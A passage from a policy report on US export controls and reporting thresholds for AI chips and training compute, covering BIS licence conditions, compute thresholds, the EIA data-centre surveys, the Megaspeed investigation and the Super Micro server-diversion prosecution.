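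If the buyer is itself a cloud company, the exporter must verify further promises about models trained on the chips. The buyer and its IaaS customers may not transfer a model's weights to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees, and may not give prohibited users remote access to the model. Unlike the 2024 proposal's requirements, these conditions continue to apply to a model after the customer stops renting the chips.

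The conditions apply to sales of any size, so a sale of eight H200s needs the same certifications as a sale of 8,000. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, but violations would be hard to detect because the customer records are in China and the exporter depends on the buyer for them. The list covers users intended at the time of the application, and the rule sets no timetable for updating it, though BIS can add conditions to an individual licence.

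A Chinese cloud company that obtains H200s in this way has to disclose its Chinese customers to the US government, but an American cloud company that rents out H200s in the United States has no general duty even to identify its customers, because the 2024 proposal never took effect.

Used chips will rarely qualify for the new policy. It applies only to exports directly from the United States, so BIS would still normally refuse a sale to China from Malaysia or Singapore. A dealer in Texas with fifty second-hand H200 servers could apply in principle, but would have to state how many chips of that model have been shipped to US customers and show that exports to China won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity. Dealers in used servers normally don't have those figures, though NVIDIA does.

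## Reporting duties that begin at a size threshold

Reporting duties that begin at a size threshold apply only to large projects, whereas identity checks like those proposed in 2024 would apply to every foreign customer of a US cloud, however little it rents. The thresholds in current laws are so high that a cloud with a few hundred GPUs could hardly host a training run that reaches them. Even on a larger cloud, the duty to report normally falls on the customer.

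### The main thresholds

| Rule | Threshold | Who reports | To whom | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, models | 10²⁶ operations | developer | Commerce Department | no, revoked in January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second | owner of the cluster | Commerce Department | no, revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | developer | European Commission | yes |
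| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | developer | state Office of Emergency Services, and the public | yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | developer | state Department of Financial Services | no, due on 1 January 2027 |

The US order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Its threshold for computing clusters applied to machines in a single data centre, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. BIS proposed detailed rules for both kinds of report in September 2024 but never finished them.

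The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The company that puts the model on the European market must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The two state laws mostly cover what happens after training. Under SB 53, a developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Some heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the RAISE Act, large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

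Only the cluster line would have required a cloud company to report its own hardware. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have made operators of very large clusters identify any customer renting enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) advised cloud companies that help certain foreign customers train a closed model above 10²⁶ operations to ask whether those customers intend to export it. Commerce never enforced the rule. No law in the table that is now in force requires a neocloud to tell anyone that it is hosting a record-sized training run.

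### How many chips, for how long

Real training runs stay well below the H100's 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion operations per second, because chips wait for data and for each other. Meta reported using 38 to 43% of the peak speed when it trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to about 16,000 H100s. At 40%, a thousand H100s perform

1,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

At that speed, 10²⁵ operations take about 293 days and 10²⁶ take about eight years. The cluster line used theoretical peak speed, so the 40% does not apply to it:

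10²⁰ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000 H100s.

The order did not say which bit length to use. At 8 bits, where the H100 is twice as fast as at 16 bits, about 50,500 chips would have reached the threshold.

| H100s | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ | Share of the cluster line (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.6 years | 16 years | 0.5% |
| 5,000 | 59 days | 1.6 years | 5% |
| 50,000 | 6 days | 59 days | 49% |

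Developers rarely train one model for much longer than a few months, because newer chips and methods would overtake it. A provider with 500 H100s is therefore very unlikely to host a run that any of these laws covers. A provider with 5,000 could host a run that passes the EU threshold in two months, but is very unlikely to host one above 10²⁶ operations. The customer would have to notify the European Commission if it put the model on the EU market.

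The provider with 50,000 GPUs could host a run above even the highest model threshold in two months. Yet the old US order would not have required it to report its cluster, which falls just short of the reporting threshold even when measured at 8-bit precision. CoreWeave's 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024 were spread over 32 data centres, an average of about 7,800 per site. Some sites were certainly bigger, but a company could still own several times the threshold in total without having a reportable cluster.

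Newer chips lower these numbers. Finishing 10²⁵ operations in 90 days takes about 3,250 H100s but only about 1,430 B200s, because each B200 is roughly 2.3 times as fast at 16 bits. HIVE, a fairly small provider, has 504 B200s, which would need about 255 days, just under three times the normal 90.

### What the counts leave out

Model thresholds count the whole training run, so splitting it among several cloud providers does not reduce the developer's total, but each provider sees only its own share. If a developer spreads 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations over five providers, each supplies about 700 H100s for 100 days and sees a customer well below the limit. Under the EU law, the run would still count but would be harder to detect. A cluster threshold would allow the split, since each site would be too small to report. Training over the internet makes such splits technically possible, though with some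 loss of efficiency.

Fine-tuning usually adds very little to a model's total training compute. Suppose a start-up downloads Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and trains it further on 10 billion tokens. That takes 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the original compute, or about 34 hours on 500 H100s. European Commission guidelines from 2025 generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

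Distillation trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, so most of the computation happens in a run that someone else has already done. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned several existing models on about 800,000 examples produced largely with its R1 model. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 63.6% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Even at a generous 10,000 tokens per example and three passes through the data, this fine-tuning would have taken about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a two-thousandth of the EU threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in June 2025 included models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, far more than it would have cost in this example.

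Ordinary use of a finished model does not count toward a training-compute threshold, although the EU counts computation used to generate training data. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. If a provider's 500 H100s ran a 70-billion-parameter model at 10% of their peak speed, they could produce about 30 billion tokens a day, enough for a very large number of automated agents. A cluster threshold suits this case better because it depends on the hardware, but 500 H100s are far below 10²⁰ operations per second.

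### Is training compute worth counting?

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work. Later models support part of this criticism. DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024, was competitive with leading American models of the time on many tests. Training it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that NVIDIA made for China. A mid-sized neocloud could own a cluster of that size.

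Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was among the strongest open-weight models when it came out in January 2026. It was trained on about 30 trillion tokens, with 32 billion parameters active for each token. Before reinforcement learning, that comes to roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which 2,000 H100s could perform in under three months. More training compute does not always produce a better frontier model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker OpenAI model.

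Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that compute is a rough measure. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend using it as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and an outsider can check it against the hardware and time used. Capability tests come later and cost more. A high threshold also exempts nearly all universities and start-ups.

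Evidence also suggests that small clusters benefit less from better algorithms than the headline figures imply. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that most of the measured gains in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 depended on scale, and that progress for small models was far slower than researchers had assumed. This strengthens the case for a size threshold when small models are trained from scratch, but less so when they are distilled, because a distilled model benefits from a larger model's training run.

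The thresholds are a reasonable way to learn about the most expensive models, but they work poorly for identifying capable models somewhat behind the frontier. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ would cover more of these models, but the fine-tuning and distillation examples used far less compute than that.

### The Diffusion Rule's exception for small shipments

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with an exception for 18 allies and partners. It limited most other countries not under arms embargoes to 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s.

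Smaller buyers could use an exception called Low Processing Performance (LPP). Each could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year without a licence:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 1,700 H100s.

*The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the same figure and notes that these shipments did not count towards the country's allocation. Buyers located in Macau or D:5 countries could not use the exception, nor could companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent was there.

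Under the exception, the buyer still had to certify that it was within its annual limit, and the exporter had to send BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of shipping. Exporters also had to give notice before a shipment of 3,200,000 TPP, about 200 H100s. BIS would therefore have learned the names of many buyers too small to meet any training threshold.

The limit for "small" still allowed a lot of computing power, however. At 40% utilisation, 1,700 H100s perform 10²⁵ operations in about 172 days. The limit renewed every January, so a company that used it fully for three years could own 5,100 H100s and do the same work in 57 days.

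The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, which should have stopped a buyer from multiplying its quota through subsidiaries, but a buyer could still use companies it did not officially own. CSIS warned that a company with no quota left might buy through another that still had some, and that exporters generally cannot see what happens to the chips after a sale. Thirty front companies could have collected 51,000 H100s in a year, slightly more than a country's three-year allocation. The rule did not let buyers use the exception to pass chips on within a country, so the difficulty would have been detecting such transfers. CSIS doubted that BIS could track the totals if it relied on buyers' own reports.

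Nobody found out, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, Commerce announced that it had told its staff not to enforce it. A year later, Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, reported in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, although Commerce acted as though it were gone. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including several licence exceptions. The new rule has its own limit of 12,000,000 TPP, less than half the limit in the old exception.

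In the meantime, exporters went back to the older controls, which did not generally require a licence for countries such as Malaysia. A company there could import 1,700 or even 17,000 H100s without BIS receiving a certificate, unless the exporter knew of a prohibited user or use. Dropping the rule ended the licence requirement for large buyers, along with the certificates that recorded small purchases.

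### The 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners

A government can also base its threshold on electricity use, which can be measured whether a data centre trains models, runs them or mines coins. The nearest US precedent is a survey of cryptocurrency miners by the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy. At the start of 2024, EIA estimated that mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of US electricity. The range was wide even though the largest mining sites draw hundreds of megawatts.

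In late January EIA launched a mandatory emergency survey to narrow it. The survey was meant to help grid operators plan for new demand, according to the Sierra Club (2024), an environmental group that supported the survey and blamed mining for higher prices and reliability risks in Texas. It went to 82 bitcoin mining companies, Fortune (2024) reported. It covered sites including Riot Platforms' mine in Rockdale, Texas, and Core Scientific's in Denton, according to Earthjustice's *Texas bitcoin miners don't have to report energy usage*. Core Scientific signed its first big hosting deal with CoreWeave a few months later, so the survey would have recorded the electricity use of a company that was about to move into AI.

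Riot and an industry group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued on 22 February. They complained of "invasive government data collection", according to Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit, Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024). They also objected that the White House budget office had given EIA emergency permission to skip the normally required step of publishing a proposed survey and inviting comments. The New Civil Liberties Alliance (2024), whose lawyers represented the plaintiffs, argued that EIA had not shown, as federal law requires, that skipping this step would prevent public harm.

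A court temporarily blocked the survey, and EIA suspended it and set aside the answers it had received. On 1 March, eight days after the lawsuit began, the government settled and withdrew the survey. No court made a final ruling on whether EIA may demand such data from miners. The survey was open to challenge mainly because EIA used an emergency procedure. A regulator that wanted reports from small GPU clouds could avoid this problem by starting with an ordinary proposal, which takes longer.

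### From miners to data centres

EIA moved more slowly with data centres. In March 2026 it began three voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies with data centres in those areas and asked each about the energy use of at least one site (EIA, 2026). According to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), the agency's administrator told Senators Warren and Hawley that a mandatory national survey would follow, this time with public notice and comment.

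EIA proposed the national survey on 27 November 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the survey would cover every US data centre designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year, each taking nearly nine hours and costing about $830. Comments close on 26 January 2027, and EIA plans to run the survey later that year. Despite the administrator's earlier letter, the notice does not specify whether answering would be mandatory.

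The 1-megawatt threshold is far lower than any of the compute thresholds. NVIDIA rates its own eight-GPU H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so a 1-megawatt site can hold about 780 H100s, less than a hundredth of the old cluster threshold. If the survey became mandatory, the provider with 5,000 H100s in one building would have to file, but those with 400 or 500 would not reach the threshold. Gaming cards would count too. Three thousand used RTX 3090s can draw more than 1 megawatt, so a data centre with that many could meet the threshold even though the export controls exempt every card inside.

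The survey would still be a poor substitute for a report on AI, because a building's energy use does not show who rented the machines or whether the machines were training a model. EIA would publish only totals, under a 2018 law that protects the confidentiality of statistical data. That law generally allows an agency to use the answers only for statistics, so BIS could not search them for unfamiliar data centres to inspect.

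## Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips at scale

Megaspeed, a private cloud company based in Singapore, became the largest buyer of NVIDIA hardware in Southeast Asia in less than three years. The US government has been investigating since 2024 whether some of that hardware went on to China. As of early December 2026, the government had announced no charges, and Megaspeed has denied all the allegations. The company was far too big to fall below a size threshold, but it is unclear who was behind it, where its chips went and who used them.

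### Owners, money and customers

In 2023, Megaspeed split from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, according to *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, World Trade Scanner's summary of a New York Times investigation. Megaspeed rents out H100 and GB200 servers and sells ordinary cloud services such as storage. Its main data centres are in Malaysia. The original investigation, *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, reported in October 2025 that only two employees were in the Singapore office on a recent weekday. This is weak evidence of anything improper, because a cloud company doesn't need many people at head office.

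The company's finances are harder to explain. Thairath Online, a Thai news site summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reported that Megaspeed had imported NVIDIA equipment worth many thousands of times its cash on hand, without saying who paid for it. A neocloud can legitimately buy far more than it could afford by itself, as CoreWeave did with its GPU-backed loans. But CoreWeave described those loans and named its largest customer in its filings, while Megaspeed has published nothing comparable.

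Most of the chips came through the US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States had sanctioned for aiding the Chinese military. Such sanctions did not normally extend to a separately incorporated subsidiary, so the American company could keep buying NVIDIA chips and selling servers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that a group of senators urged the Commerce Department to address gaps involving US-based subsidiaries of Chinese companies in a letter dated 12 November 2026.

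Megaspeed's one known customer is the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* (August 2026) cites documents reviewed by Bloomberg, according to which Alibaba uses Nvidia chips in Malaysia through Megaspeed. The two companies deal through a Singapore shell company, which is controlled by a Cayman Islands entity that Alibaba ultimately owns. Neither Alibaba nor Megaspeed commented on the documents.

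### How much hardware it bought

Published totals have risen over time, but they do not all count the same thing:

| Published | Source | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The New York Times | $2 billion of NVIDIA chips |
| December 2025 | Bloomberg | billions of dollars of imports |
| November 2026 | The Information | more than $7 billion of chip sales |

The last figure comes from a headline in The Information, a technology news site. The headline attributes the sales to ties between Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, and Alice Huang, who was Megaspeed's chief executive and is not related to him. It calls them "Chip Sales to China" and does not mention Megaspeed, so the figure may include other buyers. It also does not establish that any chips entered China. A safer estimate is that Megaspeed bought at least $2 billion of hardware, and probably much more.

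At the $600,000 quoted for a system with eight B200s, $2 billion would buy about 27,000 B200s and $7 billion about 93,000. Older chips cost less, so the actual numbers could be higher. Even 27,000 B200s would have about 80 times the computing power at which the November 2026 rule on remote access starts to apply to a data centre.

In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported more Nvidia chips than appeared to be running in its known data centres. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) summarises the findings. Tom's Hardware wrote that US officials had noticed a similar discrepancy, and that chips become much harder to trace once inside complete servers.

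Electricity gives a rough way to make such a comparison. At CoreWeave's 2024 ratio of about 1,440 watts per GPU, 27,000 GPUs need about 39 megawatts. If a company's known sites could supply only 25 megawatts, they could run about 17,000 GPUs, leaving about 10,000 unaccounted for. That gap would be a good reason to send inspectors, but it would not show where the chips are. They might be in China, in boxes waiting for a building to open, in a rented hall that the company has not disclosed, or with another buyer in Malaysia.

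### What was illegal at the time

Moving the chips from Southeast Asia to China without a US licence would have been illegal. Renting them to Chinese companies for ordinary commercial work was lawful if the chips stayed in Malaysia. When The Next Web described Alibaba's arrangement in August 2026, the enforcement arm of BIS had just begun to list countries where Chinese firms used chips remotely, although the practice broke no rule until the new one took effect on 19 November.

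The investigators also had to establish whether Megaspeed was in practice a Chinese company. Since late 2023, a seller has needed a licence to supply covered chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the delivery address is in Malaysia. If 7Road or some other Chinese company still controlled Megaspeed after the split, the sales could have been illegal even if the servers never left the country they were delivered to.

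| What may have happened | Licence needed before 19 November 2026? | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed moved chips to China | yes | imports larger than its known sites seem to hold |
| A Chinese parent controlled Megaspeed | yes, from late 2023 | its origin in 7Road and its unexplained funding |
| Chinese companies rented chips in Malaysia | no | documents about Alibaba |

The evidence is strongest for the conduct that was legal. The Alibaba documents describe a specific arrangement between named companies, while the suspicion of smuggling rests on a difference between two estimates. News coverage sometimes describes both as chips "reaching China", which makes the case for smuggling look stronger than it is.

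If Megaspeed only rented chips to Alibaba, it used a gap in what the rules cover, while smuggling chips or concealing a Chinese parent company would point to a gap in detecting violations. Megaspeed could have both rented and smuggled chips, since it had tens of thousands of them and could have kept some in Malaysia and sent others to China.

### NVIDIA's own checks

Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that NVIDIA's trade compliance team evaluates planned sales, researches customers and looks for warning signs. In October 2025, NVIDIA told reporters that it had visited several Megaspeed sites and found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted the chips.

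By then NVIDIA had already stopped supplying Megaspeed. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that an NVIDIA spokesperson told the Financial Times it had put Megaspeed on its block list in June 2025. NVIDIA stresses that it did so voluntarily. Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, and BIS had not sent NVIDIA an "is informed" letter, the formal notice that a company needs a licence to ship to a particular customer.

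NVIDIA has not publicly explained why it stopped selling to Megaspeed. Commerce investigators had asked for its Megaspeed records the month before, and it might have stopped out of caution for that reason alone, so the decision does not prove that it had found evidence of smuggling. Huang could not say under oath in December 2026 why the sales had ended, according to *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority. He also did not recall how many chips NVIDIA had sold to Megaspeed, whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries, or what checks NVIDIA had made on it.

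A supplier's site visit can confirm only that servers are running in the buildings the customer chooses to show. To find missing chips, the visitors need a full list of serial numbers, access to every site and some assurance that they won't be shown the same servers again at the next site. NVIDIA has not published a count of this kind for Megaspeed. NVIDIA also sold to Megaspeed largely through a subsidiary of Inspur, so part of the sales record belonged to that subsidiary.

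### The government investigations

In a joint statement with Commerce, the Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after its monitoring for chip diversion found suspicious activity. According to the statement, Commerce asked NVIDIA for records of direct and indirect sales in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check (an inspection of whether a buyer is using goods as declared) at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

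The statement does not include the agents' findings. The agents went with Singaporean officers, but those officers have no authority in Malaysia, where Megaspeed has its main data centres. Counting the servers there would have required a separate inspection, and neither department has announced one.

In November 2026 the New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that NVIDIA's general counsel had contacted the Commerce investigators in August 2025 and said he had permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relays the allegation that the inquiry then stalled. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), Commerce paused the inquiry at the Justice Department's request. Both accounts could be true, because the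 lawyer's contact may have preceded the transfer to the Justice Department without causing it. Public Trust Tracker, in *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), quotes Commerce as saying it acted "strictly by the book" and reports finding no public charges or court filings as of 1 December.

Commerce could have acted before it had proof of a crime. If it had sent NVIDIA an "is informed" letter in 2024, NVIDIA would have needed a licence for each further sale to Megaspeed. Commerce had also not put Megaspeed on the trade blacklist by 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). Investigators may have wanted to avoid alerting a suspect, or may have had too little evidence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting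 Megaspeed sooner, Gioino reports.

Singapore's police confirmed in October 2025 that they were investigating "suspected breaches of our domestic laws", according to CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site that repeated a CNBC report. The police did not specify which laws. Malaysia said it was continuously monitoring compliance but declined to describe the scope of any investigation. Neither government has published findings on whether the chips are still in Malaysia.

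The senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Foreign Affairs committees asked Lutnick to provide, by 1 December, records showing whether NVIDIA had contacted the investigators and whether anyone had halted the inquiry. On that day one of them, Gregory Meeks, was still saying that Congress had to learn why the administration had not told NVIDIA about its concerns. The request concerns the government's conduct, so an answer might reveal little about where the chips are.

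### What changed at NVIDIA

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that split from a Chinese gaming firm in 2023, bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips, the New York Times reported in October 2025. US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips had been diverted.

On 17 November, NVIDIA's chair said the board did not intend to bring Huang back, but on 23 November the board voted unanimously to reinstate him. NVIDIA announced that he had returned as president, chief executive and board member with immediate effect, and he testified to the Senate as chief executive on 3 December. Some coverage after the vote still called him the former chief executive. The board said senior US officials had given it confidence that his return posed no risk to national security. President Trump took credit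 for the decision (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, Associated Press).

The spying allegation remains unproven. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion about whether Alice Huang was a spy. Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was one and never gave her sensitive or confidential information. The allegation is separate from where Megaspeed's chips went. The more basic problem for customer checks is that Nvidia's head had a close personal relationship with the head of a customer his staff were supposed to scrutinise.

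Nvidia has since set up a board committee, made up only of independent directors, to oversee national security and export controls. It also created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. On 23 November it planned for the compliance chief to report to a board committee. A week later it changed the plan, and the compliance chief will now report to CEO Huang and the full board, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026).

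The change matters because a compliance officer who wants to block a large customer may have to overrule the sales side of the company, which is harder while reporting to the chief executive. The officer can still go to the board, and the new committee may provide a second route. Whether either route works will depend partly on who gets the job.

A committee of NVIDIA's independent directors is still investigating reports that Huang was the target of a foreign intelligence effort. The Securities and Exchange Commission has opened a civil inquiry into whether NVIDIA's disclosures misled investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026).

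### The December hearings

Huang spent more than 11 hours with House investigators on 1 December. Republicans counted 138 times that he said "I do not recall," according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). He testified that NVIDIA's general counsel, Tim Teter, was responsible for export compliance and customer checks. The chief executive of a company this size might well not know the details of one account, but this account was worth billions of dollars and he knew the person who ran it.

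Huang changed his position on smuggling in general. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Meeks said after the interview that Huang now agreed some NVIDIA chips had been diverted to China. Two days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing NVIDIA chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). But he said in his statement to the committee that he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China" and that NVIDIA is still investigating. A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or NVIDIA.

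Senator Andy Kim asked how NVIDIA oversees companies that rent out its chips. Huang replied that the final users are "not my customers" and that knowing who they are is "a real problem". He said NVIDIA was investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, some of which it had learned about from recent news reports. A 2023 review that traced Megaspeed's ownership might have found some of these companies, if they existed then.

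The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Its chairman, Tim Scott, has told Commerce to preserve its records on Megaspeed and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter sent since January 2025. The committee could check NVIDIA's claim that it never received a formal warning against that list.

### What to ask at the first sale

The identity checks that Commerce proposed in 2024 would not have covered Megaspeed, because it is a foreign company renting out its own chips abroad. The seller of the servers or BIS would have had to ask the questions. Inspur's US subsidiary was closest to the buyer, but it risked losing the sale, and its Chinese parent was under US sanctions. NVIDIA could have demanded answers before supplying the chips, and BIS could have done so by requiring a licence.

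An investigator would have started with Megaspeed's ownership, asking Megaspeed and 7Road for the terms of the split, including who received the shares, who could appoint directors and whether 7Road or its investors kept any right to buy the company back. Singapore's company register could confirm the named shareholders, but it would not show a private agreement to hold shares for someone else.

The next question was who was paying. A company with almost no cash needs a lender, an investor or a customer to fund a $2 billion server order, and Megaspeed's bank would have known where the payments came from. A large advance from a customer would have pointed to the eventual user. A guarantee from a Chinese company might have shown who controlled the buyer.

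Megaspeed would also have had to name its planned renters and their ultimate owners. The name of a Singapore shell company would have revealed little, because the shell was owned by a Cayman entity. Only the Cayman entity's records, or a declaration from Alibaba, would have shown the connection to Alibaba. Even with that information, approving the sale in 2023 might have been right, since the rental was legal.

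Finally, the owners of the Malaysian data centres could have confirmed how much space and power Megaspeed had reserved. If the order was too large for those buildings, the seller would have had reason to delay delivery until Megaspeed explained where the rest was going. But even a truthful answer about the first delivery could not show where the servers would be two years later. To find that out, the seller would have needed a list of serial numbers and a contractual right to inspect every site in Malaysia after the sale.

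## Prosecutions over servers resold through intermediaries

Between August 2025 and October 2026, US prosecutors brought at least six criminal cases over AI chips that intermediaries allegedly sent, or tried to send, to China. Taiwan has also brought one. Sending these chips to China without a licence was already illegal, so the cases are mainly about gaps in detection. They are better documented than the suspicions about Megaspeed because prosecutors had to set out people, dates and sums. Most of the details are still allegations, but at least two defendants have pleaded guilty.

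### The Super Micro case

The largest case concerns Super Micro, a California company that builds NVIDIA chips into servers. In March 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Each was charged with conspiring to violate export controls, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and with separate counts of conspiring to smuggle goods and conspiring to defraud the United States, which carry up to five years each.

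Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. The two men directed executives at a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. Prosecutors call this buyer Company-1 and have not publicly identified it. Many of the servers went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, then to Company-1, and finally to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. That figure covers all of its purchases, though news reports often give it as the amount smuggled. The Justice Department gives a figure for diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China. At the $600,000 quoted for a system with eight B200s, that would be about 850 servers with 6,800 chips. The alleged total for the two years must be between $510 million and $2.5 billion.

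As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted and undermined the audits. Prosecutors also allege that Chang helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

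In August 2025 the compliance team counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors allege that the defendants deceived the auditors and that the real servers were already in China. At $600,000 each, 2,107 servers would have cost about $1.26 billion, half the value of Company-1's purchases in the two years. Either many of its servers cost more than $600,000, or the count did not cover all of them.

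The Commerce Department did its own inspection in December 2025. Sun allegedly helped deceive the inspectors and made false statements to a Commerce officer about servers that had already gone to China. The indictment came three months later.

Super Micro is not a defendant, as it confirmed on the day of the indictment in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). Its chief executive, Charles Liang, later argued that the three men had deceived the company too. Its independent directors opened an investigation, and in August 2026 the company disclosed that it had dismissed several employees.

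### What Sun admitted and what Liaw denies

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Three of the counts match the March indictment, and the fourth concerns obstruction of justice. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November. The agreement requires Sun to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask. Sun is under home detention in New York and is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027.

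The plea settles Sun's guilt and makes the government's account of the scheme more credible, but it does not prove what Liaw knew or ordered. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Liaw denies the charges. If Sun testifies, Liaw's lawyers can point out that a witness awaiting sentence has a strong reason to help the prosecution.

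Liaw's trial has slipped at least once. The court first set it for 2 November 2026 (Börse Express, *Super Micro Computer Aktie*, 2026). *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports a delay to March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence. The more recent EconoTimes article reports that Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan, according to prosecutors, and remains at large.

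### The other cases

The table compares the Super Micro case with five others. The sums are not directly comparable because some are order prices, while the Tampa figure is money received from China.

| Case | Hardware | Declared buyer or destination | Value | Stage of proceedings | Check that existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
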